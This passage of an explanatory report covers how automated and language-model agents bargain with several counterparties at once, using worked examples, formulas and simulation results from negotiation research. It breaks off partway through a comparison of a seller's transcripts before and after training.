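# How AI agents negotiate with several counterparties at once and how they respond to unfair offers

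## What does bargaining with several parties at once involve?

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science that builds software agents to bargain for a person or firm, called the principal. An agent exchanges offers with a counterparty, the person or agent on the other side, until they agree or one of them leaves. Classical bargaining theory mostly studies one buyer and one seller, but real trade often involves more parties. Someone selling furniture online answers several buyers on the same evening, and a purchasing department asks many suppliers for terms. Some firms already automate this work. Walmart uses automated systems to close binding contracts with thousands of its smaller suppliers, according to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

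### One bicycle and three buyers

Suppose Maya wants to sell a used bicycle, but would rather keep it than sell it for less than $100. Three buyers write to her. Ana can pay up to $120, Ben up to $160 and Carla up to $210, and each keeps that limit private.

The surplus of a sale is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, as the textbook chapter *craigslist and the Gains from Trade* defines it for a single transaction. The bicycle is worth $100 to Maya, and that is her cost, so selling it to Ana would create $20 of surplus, to Ben $60 and to Carla $110. The price determines only how Maya and the buyer split the surplus. If Carla pays $130, Maya gains $30 and Carla gains $80.

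Each party also has a reservation price, the worst price it will accept from this counterparty. Maya's depends on her outside option, what she gets if this negotiation fails. Until someone else makes an offer, failure means keeping the bicycle, so her reservation price is $100. *Outside Options* (Muthoo, 2009) gives the example of an economist who bargains with one university over a wage while holding a fixed offer from a similar one. The fixed offer sets the least that the first university must pay.

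Now Ben makes a firm offer of $150, one that he will not withdraw while Maya talks to the others.

| Buyer | Private budget | Surplus | Prices both sides would accept at first | The same after Ben's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $120 | $20 | $100 to $120 | none |
| Ben | $160 | $60 | $100 to $160 | $150 already offered |
| Carla | $210 | $110 | $100 to $210 | $150 to $210 |

Ben's offer raises Maya's reservation price towards Ana and Carla from $100 to $150, which rules out a deal with Ana. She and Carla no longer have to bargain over $50 of their surplus, because Maya can get it from Ben. If Maya and Carla always met halfway between their limits, Ben's offer would raise the price by $25, from $155 to $180. But meeting halfway is an assumption, and in some game-theoretic models the price stays at $155, because Maya would never carry out a threat to turn down $155 from Carla to take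 $150 from Ben. Either way, the offer means she need not sell to Carla for less than $150. A vague expression of interest from Ben would secure less, and Maya would have to weigh how likely he was to follow through, which the next section covers.

Maya cannot see the budgets used in this arithmetic. She has to infer them from what the buyers say and offer, and opening bids are a poor guide. In one of the simulated markets that Liu and colleagues built, an AI seller had a stroller caddy that cost it $18.75 and was listed at $34.99. Three AI buyers with budgets of $17.64, $25.83 and $38.37 opened at $9.95, $9.28 and $10.45 respectively, so the buyer with the middle budget bid lowest. The researchers had drawn every opening bid from between 25 and 30 per cent of the list price, whatever the buyer's budget.

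The choice of buyer can matter more than skill at haggling. The buyer with $17.64 could not cover the seller's cost. A seller that took the whole surplus from the buyer with $25.83 would gain $7.08, while one that split the surplus evenly with the richest buyer would gain $9.81. But finding the richest buyer takes messages, and the seller had few. It could send each buyer at most three, and after its first two messages it had five left, two fewer than it needed to take every conversation to that limit.

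### Private conversations, shared negotiations and open markets

Maya is engaged in parallel negotiation, in which one agent bargains with several counterparties at the same time in separate conversations. Computer scientists usually use a slightly broader term, one-to-many negotiation. *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2025) defines it as a set of two-party negotiations between one central agent and several opponents, and includes cases where the agent meets its opponents one after another. Because the conversations are private, Carla does not see Ben's $150. Maya can mention it to her, but Carla cannot check whether Maya is telling the truth.

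In a multi-party negotiation, three or more participants see the same proposals and try to agree on one deal. Ana, Ben and Carla might decide to buy the bicycle together, and would then have to settle with Maya and each other who pays how much and who rides it at weekends. One person's refusal in a shared negotiation can end the deal for everyone or lead the rest to agree without that person, whereas Ben and Carla lose nothing when Maya turns Ana down in a private conversation.

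In an open market, many agents trade with many others. *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (2016) names the double auction as the typical form, in which buyers and sellers both submit prices and the auction matches them. CORE Econ's *Supply and demand* gives the example of a market for identical second-hand textbooks, where 24 students want to buy and 24 are willing to sell at a price of $8. Sellers who ask for $10 find few buyers, those who ask for $5 see a queue and realise they could charge more, and prices settle near $8. Everyone's outside option is therefore close to the going price, so a seller who refuses $5 gives up almost nothing, because somebody else will soon pay about $8.

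Parallel conversations often take place inside a larger market. Ben may well be writing to four other people with bicycles for sale, which would give him an outside option too, one that Maya cannot see. Researchers do not all use these terms the same way. Some have used "multilateral" for private conversations with many opponents, and others count one-to-many bargaining as a special case of multi-party negotiation. This report uses the definitions given above.

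### How one deal changes the others

Maya has only one bicycle to sell, so once she sells it, she has no reason to continue the other conversations. Other principals need several deals, or can afford only some of them. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag classify 22 papers by how the deals depend on one another, based on what the central agent earns from a given set of deals.

In nearly half of the papers, the agent needs only one deal, and the main risk is that it makes two. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, study a platform that needs one unit of a product and sends several agents to different sellers. If two sellers accept at nearly the same moment, the platform has to cancel one agreement, which can mean extra work, lost goodwill or legal liability. By their formula, if the platform runs three conversations and each has an even chance of ending in acceptance, the chance of at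 least two acceptances is 50 per cent.

Protocols, the rules that fix which messages count and when, offer two ways to avoid being bound by an accepted offer. About a third of the protocols in the survey require a further confirmation message before an accepted offer binds anyone. About 40 per cent allow decommitment, which lets a party withdraw from a provisional agreement, often for a penalty. Without a penalty, an agent could collect agreements and keep looking for better ones while its counterparties hold goods for a buyer who may never come back.

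Deals may also be valuable only in combination. In the survey's example, a buyer wants to make a smoothie from equal amounts of strawberries, bananas and pears, each from a different seller. Once she has five bananas and five pears, it may be worth paying a price for five strawberries that she would have refused earlier, because the other fruit is no use to her without them. Researchers have studied stricter versions in which the buyer gets nothing unless she completes the set.

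A shared budget ties deals together in another way, because an expensive purchase from one seller lowers what the buyer can offer all the others. If a set of deals *A* exceeds the budget, every larger set that contains *A* does too, so the agent knows when to stop adding deals. But if it still lacks ingredients for a smoothie, it has a reason to keep buying. If the agent needs certain items and is allowed to back out of deals, it can first secure a complete set and then try to replace the most expensive items.

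An agent is easier to design when each deal has a value of its own, because a coordinating program can then give every conversation a target and reuse strategies developed for two-party bargaining. This approach fails when only the whole set of deals has a value. *Automated Negotiation League 2025* (Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag, 2025), which presents a contest for negotiating programs, gives the example of a woman called Claire, who wants to have dinner with two friends on separate evenings and calls them one after the other. Tuesday is her best single evening, worth 0.7 to her on a scale from 0 to 1. Monday and Wednesday together are worth 0.9, but either of them combined with Tuesday is worth only 0.3. If she arranges Tuesday with the first friend, she gets the best deal available in that call but can no longer have the best pair.

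### The ultimatum game

An agent with several counterparties can reject a poor offer and negotiate with the others. Economists use the ultimatum game to study how people respond to offers when they have no such alternative. In the version in CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a proposer provisionally receives $100 and offers the responder a share, *y*. If the responder accepts, they get *y* and the proposer keeps 100 − *y*. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The players are anonymous, and the proposer makes only one offer, with no counter-offers allowed.

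Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, solves the game by working backward from the last move, assuming that each player cares only about their own money. The responder accepts any offer above zero because rejecting it would leave them with nothing, and is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of exactly zero. A proposer who foresees this offers nothing, or the smallest coin available, and keeps the rest. Osborne attributes this uneven split to the one-sided rules, since allowing counter-offers can lead to a more even division.

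People do not play this way, and they refuse low offers often enough for proposers to fear it. CORE Econ shows how a concern for fairness would change the responder's decision. Suppose that the norm is an equal split, and that refusing an offer below $50 gives the responder a satisfaction worth *R*(50 − *y*), where *R* measures how strongly the responder feels about the norm. The responder refuses when *y* is smaller than that satisfaction, that is, when the offer is below 50*R*/(1 + *R*). With *R* = 0 the responder accepts any offer, with *R* = 1 the limit is $25, and with *R* = 4 it is $40. Like Maya, the responder has a minimum price, but it comes from feelings about the split rather than from anyone else's offers.

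### Three kinds of agent

The oldest negotiating agents follow programmed strategies, which are rules written by a designer, such as starting high, conceding slowly and then conceding faster as the deadline approaches. Other agents use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. In a language-model agent, a large language model writes the offers and accompanying messages, usually from instructions in ordinary prose.

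Many current systems mix these methods. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model as a seller. For each sale, the model received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the gap between cost and list price it captured. It received 0 if it made no deal and −1 if it offered or agreed to sell below cost. In Xu and Zhu's system, a conventional program directs language-model agents. The program decides how many sellers to approach and sets a maximum price, and a separate layer of software blocks any offer above that price.

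An agent's reason for refusing an offer depends on how the agent was built. A programmed agent rejects an offer as unfair only if someone wrote that rule into it. An agent trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for profit gains nothing by rejecting a lopsided split, unless refusing brings better offers later. Language models are harder to predict because they learned from text written by people, who do object to such splits.

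### A better deal elsewhere, or an unfair offer

Suppose Carla offers Maya's agent $115 for the bicycle and says it is her final offer. If Ben's firm offer of $150 still stands, the agent should refuse, because Maya gets $35 more by selling to Ben. The agent should refuse even if Carla can't afford to pay more.

If there is no other buyer, refusing costs Maya $15. She might still want to refuse because Carla would take $95 of the surplus and leave her with $15, but to object on that ground she would have to know Carla's budget or guess it well. In the ultimatum game the responder knows the size of the sum, which is one reason the game isolates unfairness so well. Another is that there is only one offer, whereas in ordinary haggling a refusal may just be a request for a better price. Osborne points out that people who deal with each other repeatedly gain from a reputation for turning down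 paltry offers, and some may carry that habit into a game where it earns them nothing.

We can't tell from a refused offer of $115 alone which reason was behind the refusal. An experimenter can learn more by changing the number of proposers or responders. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008), in *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, did this with 238 students in Zurich. With one proposer and one responder, the responder's average share in accepted deals was 42 per cent. Adding a second proposer raised it to roughly 75 per cent, and a responder could turn down 40 to take 75 without caring about fairness. When the researchers instead added a second responder who could accept the same offer, the share fell to roughly 20 per cent.

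The responders' expectations about their rivals explain most of that fall. Those who thought that the other responder would accept were less willing to refuse, since refusing would not stop the proposer from keeping the money. Self-interest alone cannot explain the fall, because purely self-interested responders would already have accepted offers of almost nothing. Refusal on grounds of fairness therefore also depends on how many parties are bargaining, even when none of them has a better offer to turn to.

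## When should an agent refuse a low offer, and how many negotiations should it run?

An agent that cares only about its principal's money should refuse an offer whenever it expects to do better by refusing. Maya could easily decide whether to accept Carla's offer because she already had a firm offer of $150 from Ben. More often, an agent has to compare an offer with others that nobody has made yet.

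### The value of going on

Suppose Maya's three buyers have lost interest, and new ones come to see the bicycle one at a time. Each makes a single offer, which Maya must accept or refuse immediately, and a buyer she refuses does not come back. On a scale from 0 to 1, an offer of 0 leaves her no better off than keeping the bicycle, an offer of 1 is the best she could hope for, and every value in between is equally likely. Let *v*(*k*) be what she gets on average with *k* buyers still to come, if she decides well.

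With no buyers left she keeps the bicycle, so *v*(0) = 0. With one buyer left she should take whatever that buyer offers, which is 0.5 on average, so *v*(1) = 0.5. With two left, she should refuse the next offer if it is below 0.5, because the last buyer will offer that much on average. Half of the time she refuses and gets an average of 0.5 from the last buyer. The other half of the time she accepts an offer between 0.5 and 1, which is 0.75 on average. So *v*(2) is the average of 0.5 and 0.75, which is 0.625.

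Every further step works the same way. Write *v* for the value of the buyers who remain after the next one. The next offer falls below *v* with probability *v*, and then Maya goes on and expects *v*. With probability 1 − *v* the offer is higher, and she accepts an average of (1 + *v*)/2. Adding the two cases gives *v*² + (1 − *v*)(1 + *v*)/2, which simplifies to

*v*(*k*) = (1 + *v*(*k* − 1)²)/2

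Baarslag and Hindriks (2013), in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, prove that no other rule does better on average against random offers of this kind. They considered one opponent who makes a series of offers before a deadline, but the arithmetic is the same for a series of counterparties who make one offer each. The last column below gives the limits in dollars for offers from $100 to $200.

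| Buyers still to come | Refuse offers below | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | $150 |
| 2 | 0.625 | $162.50 |
| 3 | 0.695 | $169.50 |
| 10 | 0.861 | $186 |
| 100 | 0.981 | $198 |

An offer of 0.4, or $140, is therefore too low if at least one more buyer is coming, but worth taking otherwise. Maya has reason to refuse it even if she doesn't care about fairness, because the last buyer will offer 0.5 on average. There is still a 40% chance that the last buyer will offer less than 0.4.

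The limits depend on several assumptions. If each wait takes 0.05 off Maya's result, her limits with one, two and three buyers to come fall to 0.45, 0.551 and 0.602, and they would never exceed 0.684 however many buyers were to come. If the buyers leave their offers open, as Ben did, she can collect them all and take the best, which averages 0.667 with two buyers and 0.75 with three. The limits also depend on how the offers are spread. Baarslag and Hindriks worked them out for a simulated negotiation over tobacco control between England and Zimbabwe, in which few of the possible deals are very good or very bad. With one offer to come the limit was 0.573 instead of 0.5, but with 100 to come it was only 0.934.

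Random offers can be a reasonable model of a counterparty who is trying to reach a deal, because the counterparty often does not know what the agent wants. When a deal has several terms, a concession on one of them may be of no use to the other side. In a 2011 contest between negotiating programs, only a quarter of the moves gave the opponent a better offer than the one before. Baarslag and Hindriks also tested their rule against programs from that contest and the previous year's, and it beat all of them, with either 10 or 100 offers to come. However, the opponent in those tests bid at random, as the rule assumes. The rule would need changing for a buyer who responds to a refusal by raising the price.

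### One coordinator, many conversations

When an agent negotiates with several parties at once, the value of continuing one negotiation changes as the others develop. In *Intelligent Agents for Automated One-to-Many e-Commerce Negotiation*, Rahwan, Kowalczyk and Pham (2002) handled this by giving one buyer several agents, each bargaining with a different party. After every cycle, the agents reported to a coordinating agent, which judged how each was doing and issued new instructions. Rahwan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated trade in personal computers.

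Nguyen and Jennings, in *Coordinating multiple concurrent negotiations*, describe three simple rules that a coordinator can follow, which they attribute to Rahwan and colleagues. A "desperate" buyer takes the first deal that any of its agents reaches and ends the other conversations. A "patient" buyer lets every conversation finish and then picks the best deal. An "optimized patient" buyer does the same, but announces each deal to the remaining agents so that none of them accepts anything worse. The announcement automatically changes the reservation price in every other conversation, as Ben's offer did for Maya.

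A reservation price tells an agent where to stop but not how fast to get there. Most designs let the offer depend on how much time has gone. If a buyer opens at one price and has a limit, its offer in round *t* of *T* is

offer = opening price + (limit − opening price) × (*t*/*T*)ᵉ

where *e* sets the pace. Take a buyer who opens at $100, can go to $200 and has ten rounds. With *e* = 1 the offer rises steadily and reaches $150 in round five. With *e* = 0.5 the buyer concedes early and is already at $171, while with *e* = 3 it has moved only to $112.50 and leaves most of its concessions for the end. If another seller has already agreed to $160, the coordinator lowers the limit, and the steady buyer's offer in round five becomes $130. Rules like this come from experience more than theory. Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues, in *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*,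 note that most time-based strategies are heuristic and leave open what the right pace is.

Nguyen and Jennings's coordinator chooses a tough or soft approach for each seller separately. It keeps a record of how often each approach has led to a deal with each type of seller, and how good those deals were. In their example, 45 of 100 sellers concede readily and 55 do not. A tough approach gets a deal from 60 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second, while a soft approach gets a deal from 35 per cent of the first and 75 per cent of the second. Tough deals are worth more, so the two approaches have almost the same expected value, 0.243 for tough and 0.244 for soft. The coordinator therefore uses the soft approach with the first seller and counts that seller as one of the 55. That leaves 45 sellers who concede readily among the remaining 99, a slightly higher share, so the coordinator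 chooses the tough approach for the second seller.

After a few rounds, the coordinator reclassifies the sellers based on the offers they have made and changes its approach where that seems worthwhile. In simulations with 5 to 30 sellers, a buyer using this method did 6 to 8 per cent better than the best of the three simple rules. Its average result rose from 0.56 with 5 sellers to 0.70 with 30, compared with 0.76 and 0.81 for a buyer who knew everything about the sellers. In the negotiations where the buyer changed approach, it reached a deal it would otherwise have missed 30 to 40 per cent of the time, but lost a deal it would have had 12 per cent of the time. It also needed more than about ten rounds to learn anything useful about a seller.

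### The cost of backing out

That buyer had an unfair advantage because a provisional deal bound only the seller. Nguyen and Jennings removed the advantage in a companion paper, *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*, by letting either side withdraw if it paid a decommitment fee. The fee was a percentage of the deal's value, and the percentage rose until the buyer's deadline, when a replacement is hardest to find.

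Suppose the buyer makes a deal worth 0.58 in round 6 of 10, and the fee for leaving it rises steadily from 5 per cent of its value in that round to 10 per cent in the last. By round 9 the fee is 8.75 per cent, or 0.051, so the buyer should switch only for a deal worth more than 0.631. To test whether waiting would be better, the program also compares the new deal, minus the fee, with the offers it predicts from the other sellers, allowing for the time that remains.

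In the simulations, high fees for leaving a deal hurt the buyer. With sellers who left whenever they got a better offer, raising the fee from 5 to 100 per cent cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from about 97 to 84 per cent, and the value of the final deal from 0.61 to 0.46. High fees kept the buyer in an early, mediocre deal when better ones were available, and if the seller then left, little time remained to find another. Even with sellers who never left, the value fell from 0.63 to 0.40. But the researchers had fixed in advance how readily each type of seller would leave, so we can learn little from the results about how far a fee would deter a real seller. An and Lesser (2011), in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, suggest that the two parties bargain over the fee instead of taking one that somebody else has set.

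In these simulations, a choosy buyer got better deals than one that accepted every offer, and at least as many, because accepting every offer gave more sellers the chance to back out later. Nguyen and Jennings had expected the choosy buyer to get fewer deals.

### Spare agreements when every item is needed

Backing out is riskier for a buyer who needs several items and can use none of them without the rest. *Strategic agents for multi-resource negotiation* (An, Lesser and Sim, 2010) presents an agent designed for this case. The agent is given only a total budget, bargains for all the items at once, and may hold more than one tentative agreement per item in case a seller withdraws. It sets earlier deadlines for items that are scarce compared with the others, so that any failure comes before it has paid for everything else.

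In every round, the agent redivides its budget and updates each item's reservation price. An item's share grows with the price the agent expects to pay and with the risk that bargaining over it will fail. The share shrinks as the agent collects agreements it expects to last. The agent divides the item's weight by (1 + *n*)², where *n* is the expected number of such agreements.

Suppose a buyer with $300 needs a bicycle frame and a pair of wheels, which look equally expensive and equally hard to get, so the buyer starts with a limit of $150 for each. The buyer then makes a tentative deal for wheels that has a 50% chance of surviving, so *n* = 0.5 and the weight of the wheels falls to 1/2.25, or 0.44. If nothing else changes, the limit for the frame rises to about $208, and the limit for a backup set of wheels falls to about $92.

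Over about a million simulated runs, this agent obtained every item 59 per cent of the time, while three simpler programs did so 25 to 27 per cent of the time. Its average utility, on a scale whose top is close to 1, was 0.206, against 0.019 to 0.033 for the others. The comparison somewhat favours this agent, because the researchers had adapted the simpler programs from methods for buying a single item and allowed them only one tentative agreement per item. Tests with parts of the agent removed are more informative. Its utility fell to 0.111 without the moving reservation prices and to 0.144 without spare agreements.

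### Choosing the number of conversations and the price together

In all these designs, the agent negotiates with every available seller. That made sense when each conversation cost almost nothing, but a language-model agent uses paid computing time in every exchange, and each extra seller may accept an offer and then have to be turned down. Xu and Zhu treat the number of conversations as a decision to be made together with the price.

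Their platform, which needs one unit, has already promised it to a customer and has time for only one round of conversations, so it has to start them all at once. It picks the number of conversations, *m*, and one price cap, *b*, which is the most that any of its agents may pay. Each seller has a private minimum price, and *q* is the chance that a given seller accepts at the cap. The chance that at least one seller accepts is then *S* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ, and the expected profit is

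profit = (*V* − *b*)*S* − *L*(1 − *S*) − *κm* − *δ*(*mq* − *S*)

*V* is the order's value to the platform before it pays a seller, *L* is the loss if it finds no seller, *κ* is the cost of each conversation, and *δ* is the cost of cancelling each acceptance beyond the one it needs. On average *mq* sellers accept, so *mq* − *S* is the expected number of unwanted acceptances. The formula assumes the platform always pays the full cap, although an agent that haggles well would sometimes pay less.

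Xu and Zhu's reference market has 20 sellers, whose minimum prices are spread evenly between 0.48 and 1.52, in units where the average is 1. It sets *V* = 1.4, *L* = 0.2, *κ* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05. The best plan is to talk to 13 sellers with a cap of 0.648, at which each has a 16.1% chance of accepting.

| Term | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| (*V* − *b*)*S* | Gain from filling the order | 0.752 × 0.898 = 0.675 |
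| *L*(1 − *S*) | Loss when nobody accepts | 0.2 × 0.102 = 0.020 |
| *κm* | Cost of the conversations | 0.01 × 13 = 0.130 |
| *δ*(*mq* − *S*) | Cost of cancelling extra acceptances | 0.05 × 1.195 = 0.060 |
| Profit | The first amount minus the other three | 0.465 |

A platform that could talk to only one seller would do best with a cap of about 1.04, filling the order 54 per cent of the time and earning 0.092. A platform that talks to 13 sellers pays much less and still fills the order 90 per cent of the time, although five in six sellers turn it down. It often has to cancel, however, because two or more sellers accept in about 64 per cent of orders.

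Each of the platform's agents will refuse to pay 0.70 for something worth 1.4, even though a failed order costs another 0.2, because one of the twelve other negotiations will probably lead to a lower price.

### Why each extra conversation adds less

An extra conversation changes the outcome only if every other seller refuses and the new one accepts. With *m* conversations already running, the chance of that is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵐ, which shrinks by the same proportion with each added conversation. Each one still adds the same expected cost, *κ* to run it plus *δq* for possible cancellation.

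At the reference market's cap, a second conversation adds 0.117 to profit. The thirteenth adds only 0.0016, and a fourteenth would reduce profit by about as much, so the platform stops at 13 and doesn't negotiate with the other seven sellers. More sellers in the market would not make a fourteenth conversation more valuable at that cap.

The best number of negotiations depends on their costs and on the mix of sellers. When Xu and Zhu raised the cost of a conversation from 0.001 to 0.06, the best number fell from 20 to 4, and the platform compensated with a higher cap, which raised each seller's chance of accepting from 0.117 to 0.325. Raising the cost of a cancellation from 0 to 0.20 cut the best number from 15 to 9. When the sellers were split into a cheap group and a smaller expensive group, with the same average price and nearly the same spread, the best number was only five.

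### Why more conversations justify a lower cap

If the platform raises its cap slightly, it pays more on every order it fills, and it fills an order with probability *S*. It gains an order it would otherwise have lost only if one seller accepts because of the increase and the other *m* − 1 all refuse. With more conversations, the platform is more likely to pay the higher price but less likely to have needed it. If a platform with 13 conversations used the cap that suits a single conversation, the chance that the other 12 sellers would all refuse would be less than 1 in 10,000.

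The proof puts this trade-off into an equation. Let *C*(*q*) be the cap that gives each seller a chance *q* of accepting, and *C*′(*q*) the rate at which the cap has to rise as *q* does. At the best *q*,

*C*(*q*) + *C*′(*q*)*A* + *δ*[1/(1 − *q*)ᵐ⁻¹ − 1] = *V* + *L*, where *A* = *S*/[*m*(1 − *q*)ᵐ⁻¹]

The left side gets larger as *q* rises. It also gets larger, or at least no smaller, when *m* rises and *q* stays the same. This is because *A* equals *q* times the average of the *m* numbers 1, 1/(1 − *q*), 1/(1 − *q*)² and so on. Each number is larger than the one before, so a longer list has a higher average. The right side contains neither *m* nor *q*, so when the platform adds a conversation, *q* has to fall to keep the two sides equal, and the cap falls with it.

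For this, Xu and Zhu need each further gain in the chance of acceptance to cost at least as much as the one before, and the best *q* to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

### When a wide spread of prices helps

When sellers' minimum prices spread more widely around the same average, there are more bargains but also more sellers who want too much. This helps the platform if its cap is below the average, because it wants only the cheapest sellers and their prices fall. It hurts if the cap is above the average, because the platform is paying for reliability, and the same reliability now costs more. If the spread is symmetric, the effect reverses at *q* = 0.5.

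The reference market shows both effects. When the standard deviation of sellers' prices rises from 0.30 to 0.35, profit under the best plan rises from 0.465 to 0.519, and the best number of conversations rises from 13 to 14. But for a platform that runs only one conversation and whose cap is above the average, profit falls from 0.092 to 0.090. These prices are the lowest that sellers would accept, and the spread of listed prices may be different.

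### How much the simpler policies lose

Xu and Zhu compared their method with four simpler policies in 1,944 simulated markets, covering every combination of six seller counts, four price spreads and three values each of *V*, *L*, *κ* and *δ*. They measured each policy's profit beyond what the platform would get by cancelling the order at once, as a share of the most that any plan could make.

| Policy | Share of the attainable surplus |
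|---|---|
| Best number of conversations and best cap | 100% |
| Contact every seller, with the best cap | 85.7% |
| Cap at the average price, with the best number | 72.7% |
| One conversation, with the best cap | 61.4% |
| Cap that 80% of sellers accept, with the best number | 44.0% |

The joint method searches all the plans that the others choose from, so it could not do worse than they did, and what matters is the size of the gaps. Contacting everyone came within 1 per cent of the best result in nearly 63 per cent of the markets, which makes it a reasonable policy when there are few sellers. It does badly when there are many, and in 11 per cent of the markets it was so wasteful that the platform would have done better to cancel the order. When 50 sellers were available, the best plan used 17 conversations on average. Setting a cap high enough for most sellers to accept looks like the safest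 policy, but it did worst.

It is unclear how these averages would carry over to real purchasing, because the researchers chose markets to cover a range of conditions, without weighting them by how common they are, and did not base the costs on actual bills. They simulated acceptances directly from the formulas. No language model wrote a message, and no seller adapted to the buyer's behaviour, so the results concern the limits a planner would set for language-model agents, not how well the agents would bargain within them. The model also covers only one item and one round of conversations. If the platform could try again quickly and cheaply after a failure, approaching sellers one after another, as Maya does with her queue of buyers, would work at least as well as negotiating with several at once.

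The planner also needs the probability that a seller will accept each price. When it estimated this from 25 past sellers, its profit in the market with the wider spread averaged 0.069 less than the best plan's 0.519. With 1,000 past sellers, the gap was 0.003. These tests used each past seller's true minimum price, whereas a real buyer knows only which offers sellers accepted or refused.

### When sellers refuse together

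Ignoring links between sellers does far more harm than having too little data. The formula for *S* assumes that each seller's refusal is independent of the others'. If all the sellers buy from the same factory and the factory raises its price, they will all refuse at once, and 14 conversations will offer little more protection than one.

Xu and Zhu tested this in the market with the wider spread. They gave the sellers a shared random shock, with a correlation of 0.7, and left each seller's own chance of accepting unchanged. The original plan of 14 conversations, each with a 0.151 chance of success, had an expected profit of 0.519 but earned 0.042 with the shock. The average number of acceptances stayed the same, but many sellers accepted on some orders and none on others. By the profit formula, the share of orders that the platform filled must have dropped from 90 to about 45 per cent.

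A single conversation would have done better, earning 0.090 in this market, because correlation between sellers doesn't affect a platform that talks to only one. When the planner accounted for the correlation, it cut the number of conversations to four and raised the cap until each seller had a 0.363 chance of accepting. Profit rose back to 0.169, about a third of what the platform could earn from independent sellers.

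## How do learning agents choose whom to bargain with?

Xu and Zhu's planner decides how many sellers to approach but not which ones, because it cannot tell them apart before the conversations start. Once they start, each bid gives an agent some evidence about who might pay more or accept less. A programmer can write rules for using that evidence, as Nguyen and Jennings did for their coordinator, or an agent can learn how to use it from practice.

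### A buyer that learned from older programs

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation*, Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) trained a buyer agent to bargain with several sellers at once over the price of a second-hand laptop. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which the learner is a neural network.

The buyer observed the number of sellers it was dealing with, the number of rival buyers, the stage of the conversation, the best offer so far, the time left, and its own opening price and price limit. One network chose whether to make a counter-offer, accept, ask the seller to reserve the laptop, confirm the purchase or leave. A second network set the price of any counter-offer. The buyer received a larger reward for a cheaper deal, and lost a point if it ended without a deal or bid more than the sellers were already asking.

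A buyer that learned from scratch, starting with random behaviour, reached a deal in only 65 per cent of negotiations and paid more than its own limit on average. Bagga and colleagues therefore had the buyer's network first copy an existing programmed strategy, called CONAN, from 500 simulated runs, and then improve by reinforcement learning over 500 more. Against sellers who conceded early, CONAN reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and averaged 0.27 on a scale where 0 means paying the limit and 1 means paying the opening price. The trained buyer reached a deal 87 per cent of the time, averaged 0.29 and took less than half as long.

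These gains were small and did not appear in every test. When the price ranges of buyers and sellers overlapped completely, the trained buyer closed about as many deals as CONAN. Another buyer, which first learned by copying a weaker program, went on to get better prices than that program but closed fewer deals. Practice helped more when the sellers changed. A network that had only copied CONAN's play against one kind of seller scored 0.16 against a different kind, while a buyer that also had 500 practice runs with the new sellers scored 0.26.

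This buyer opened a conversation with every seller in its market, but an agent has to choose between counterparties when it can't talk to all of them at length.

### Three buyers and seven messages

Liu and colleagues created that shortage in the simulated market with the stroller caddy. Their seller can send seven messages in total to three buyers, with at most three to any one buyer. All three buyers open with a bid. After that, each buyer replies only when the seller messages it.

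Every message from the seller contains reasoning that no buyer sees, the name of the buyer who will receive the message, a short text to that buyer, and a formal move. In the formal move, the seller can propose a price, accept one of that buyer's bids, or end the whole sale. Software acts only on this move, so nobody has to judge from the text whether the two sides have a deal.

After each exchange, the seller sees all the bids and how many messages it has left. A bid stays open until the buyer leaves or has received three messages, so the seller can hold one buyer's bid open while it tests the others, as Maya could with Ben's $150. Accepting a bid also uses a message. A seller that writes once to each of the three buyers has four messages left, more than it can still send to any one of them. It can therefore test all three and return to the best, but it cannot have long conversations with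 everyone.

The seller's reward for a deal is its share of the gap between cost and list price, (price − cost)/(list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1. The seller gets a penalty of −1 if it goes below cost, writes to a buyer who is no longer available, or breaks the message format. The formula doesn't depend on which buyer gets the item, so the seller has to learn for itself that the choice matters.

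Each sale has three buyers, in random order, who can pay 40 to 55, 65 to 80, and 100 to 115 per cent of the list price. Language models acting as buyers tend to reveal their limits by bidding more when they can afford more, so the researchers set the opening bids themselves. This hid the buyers' limits, as the richest buyer made the highest opening bid in 31.7 per cent of sales, close to the one in three expected by chance.

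The seller was Qwen3-30B, an openly available language model with 30 billion parameters. It trained against three copies of the same model, which members of the group had already trained as buyers in an earlier study of one-to-one bargaining. The buyers stayed fixed while training updated the seller 72 times, using 802 products with real Amazon prices.

### What the seller learned first

At the start, the seller offered or accepted a price below its cost in about a quarter of sales. The first 12 adjustments cut that to about one in 200 and changed little else. This improvement came first because the seller's deals were capturing only about 5 per cent of the gap, so under the reward formula one below-cost price cancelled the reward from 20 deals.

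Between the 12th and 30th adjustments, the seller learned to raise its deal rate from about 46 to 62 per cent. It did this by talking to fewer buyers, 2.05 on average instead of 2.30, and focusing its messages on whichever conversation seemed closest to a deal. It still sold at prices only a little above cost.

The seller learned to find the richest buyer only after that. Between the 30th and the last adjustment, the share of deals that went to that buyer rose from 56 to 97 per cent, and the share of the gap that the seller captured in each deal rose from about 15 to 68 per cent. The number of buyers it contacted rose again to about 2.55. The two improvements came together because the seller could get close to the list price only from the richest buyer.

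### The stroller caddy, sold twice

Liu and colleagues give transcripts of the seller before and after training. In both, the seller is offering a caddy that cost it $18.75 and has a list price of $34.99.

The untrained seller wrote only to the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50. It asked for $22, and the buyer offered $18. It then asked for $20, calling that its minimum, but accepted the buyer's offer of $19. It made 25 cents, or 1.5 per cent of the gap. This buyer could have paid $25.40, and a buyer the seller never contacted could have paid $40.11.

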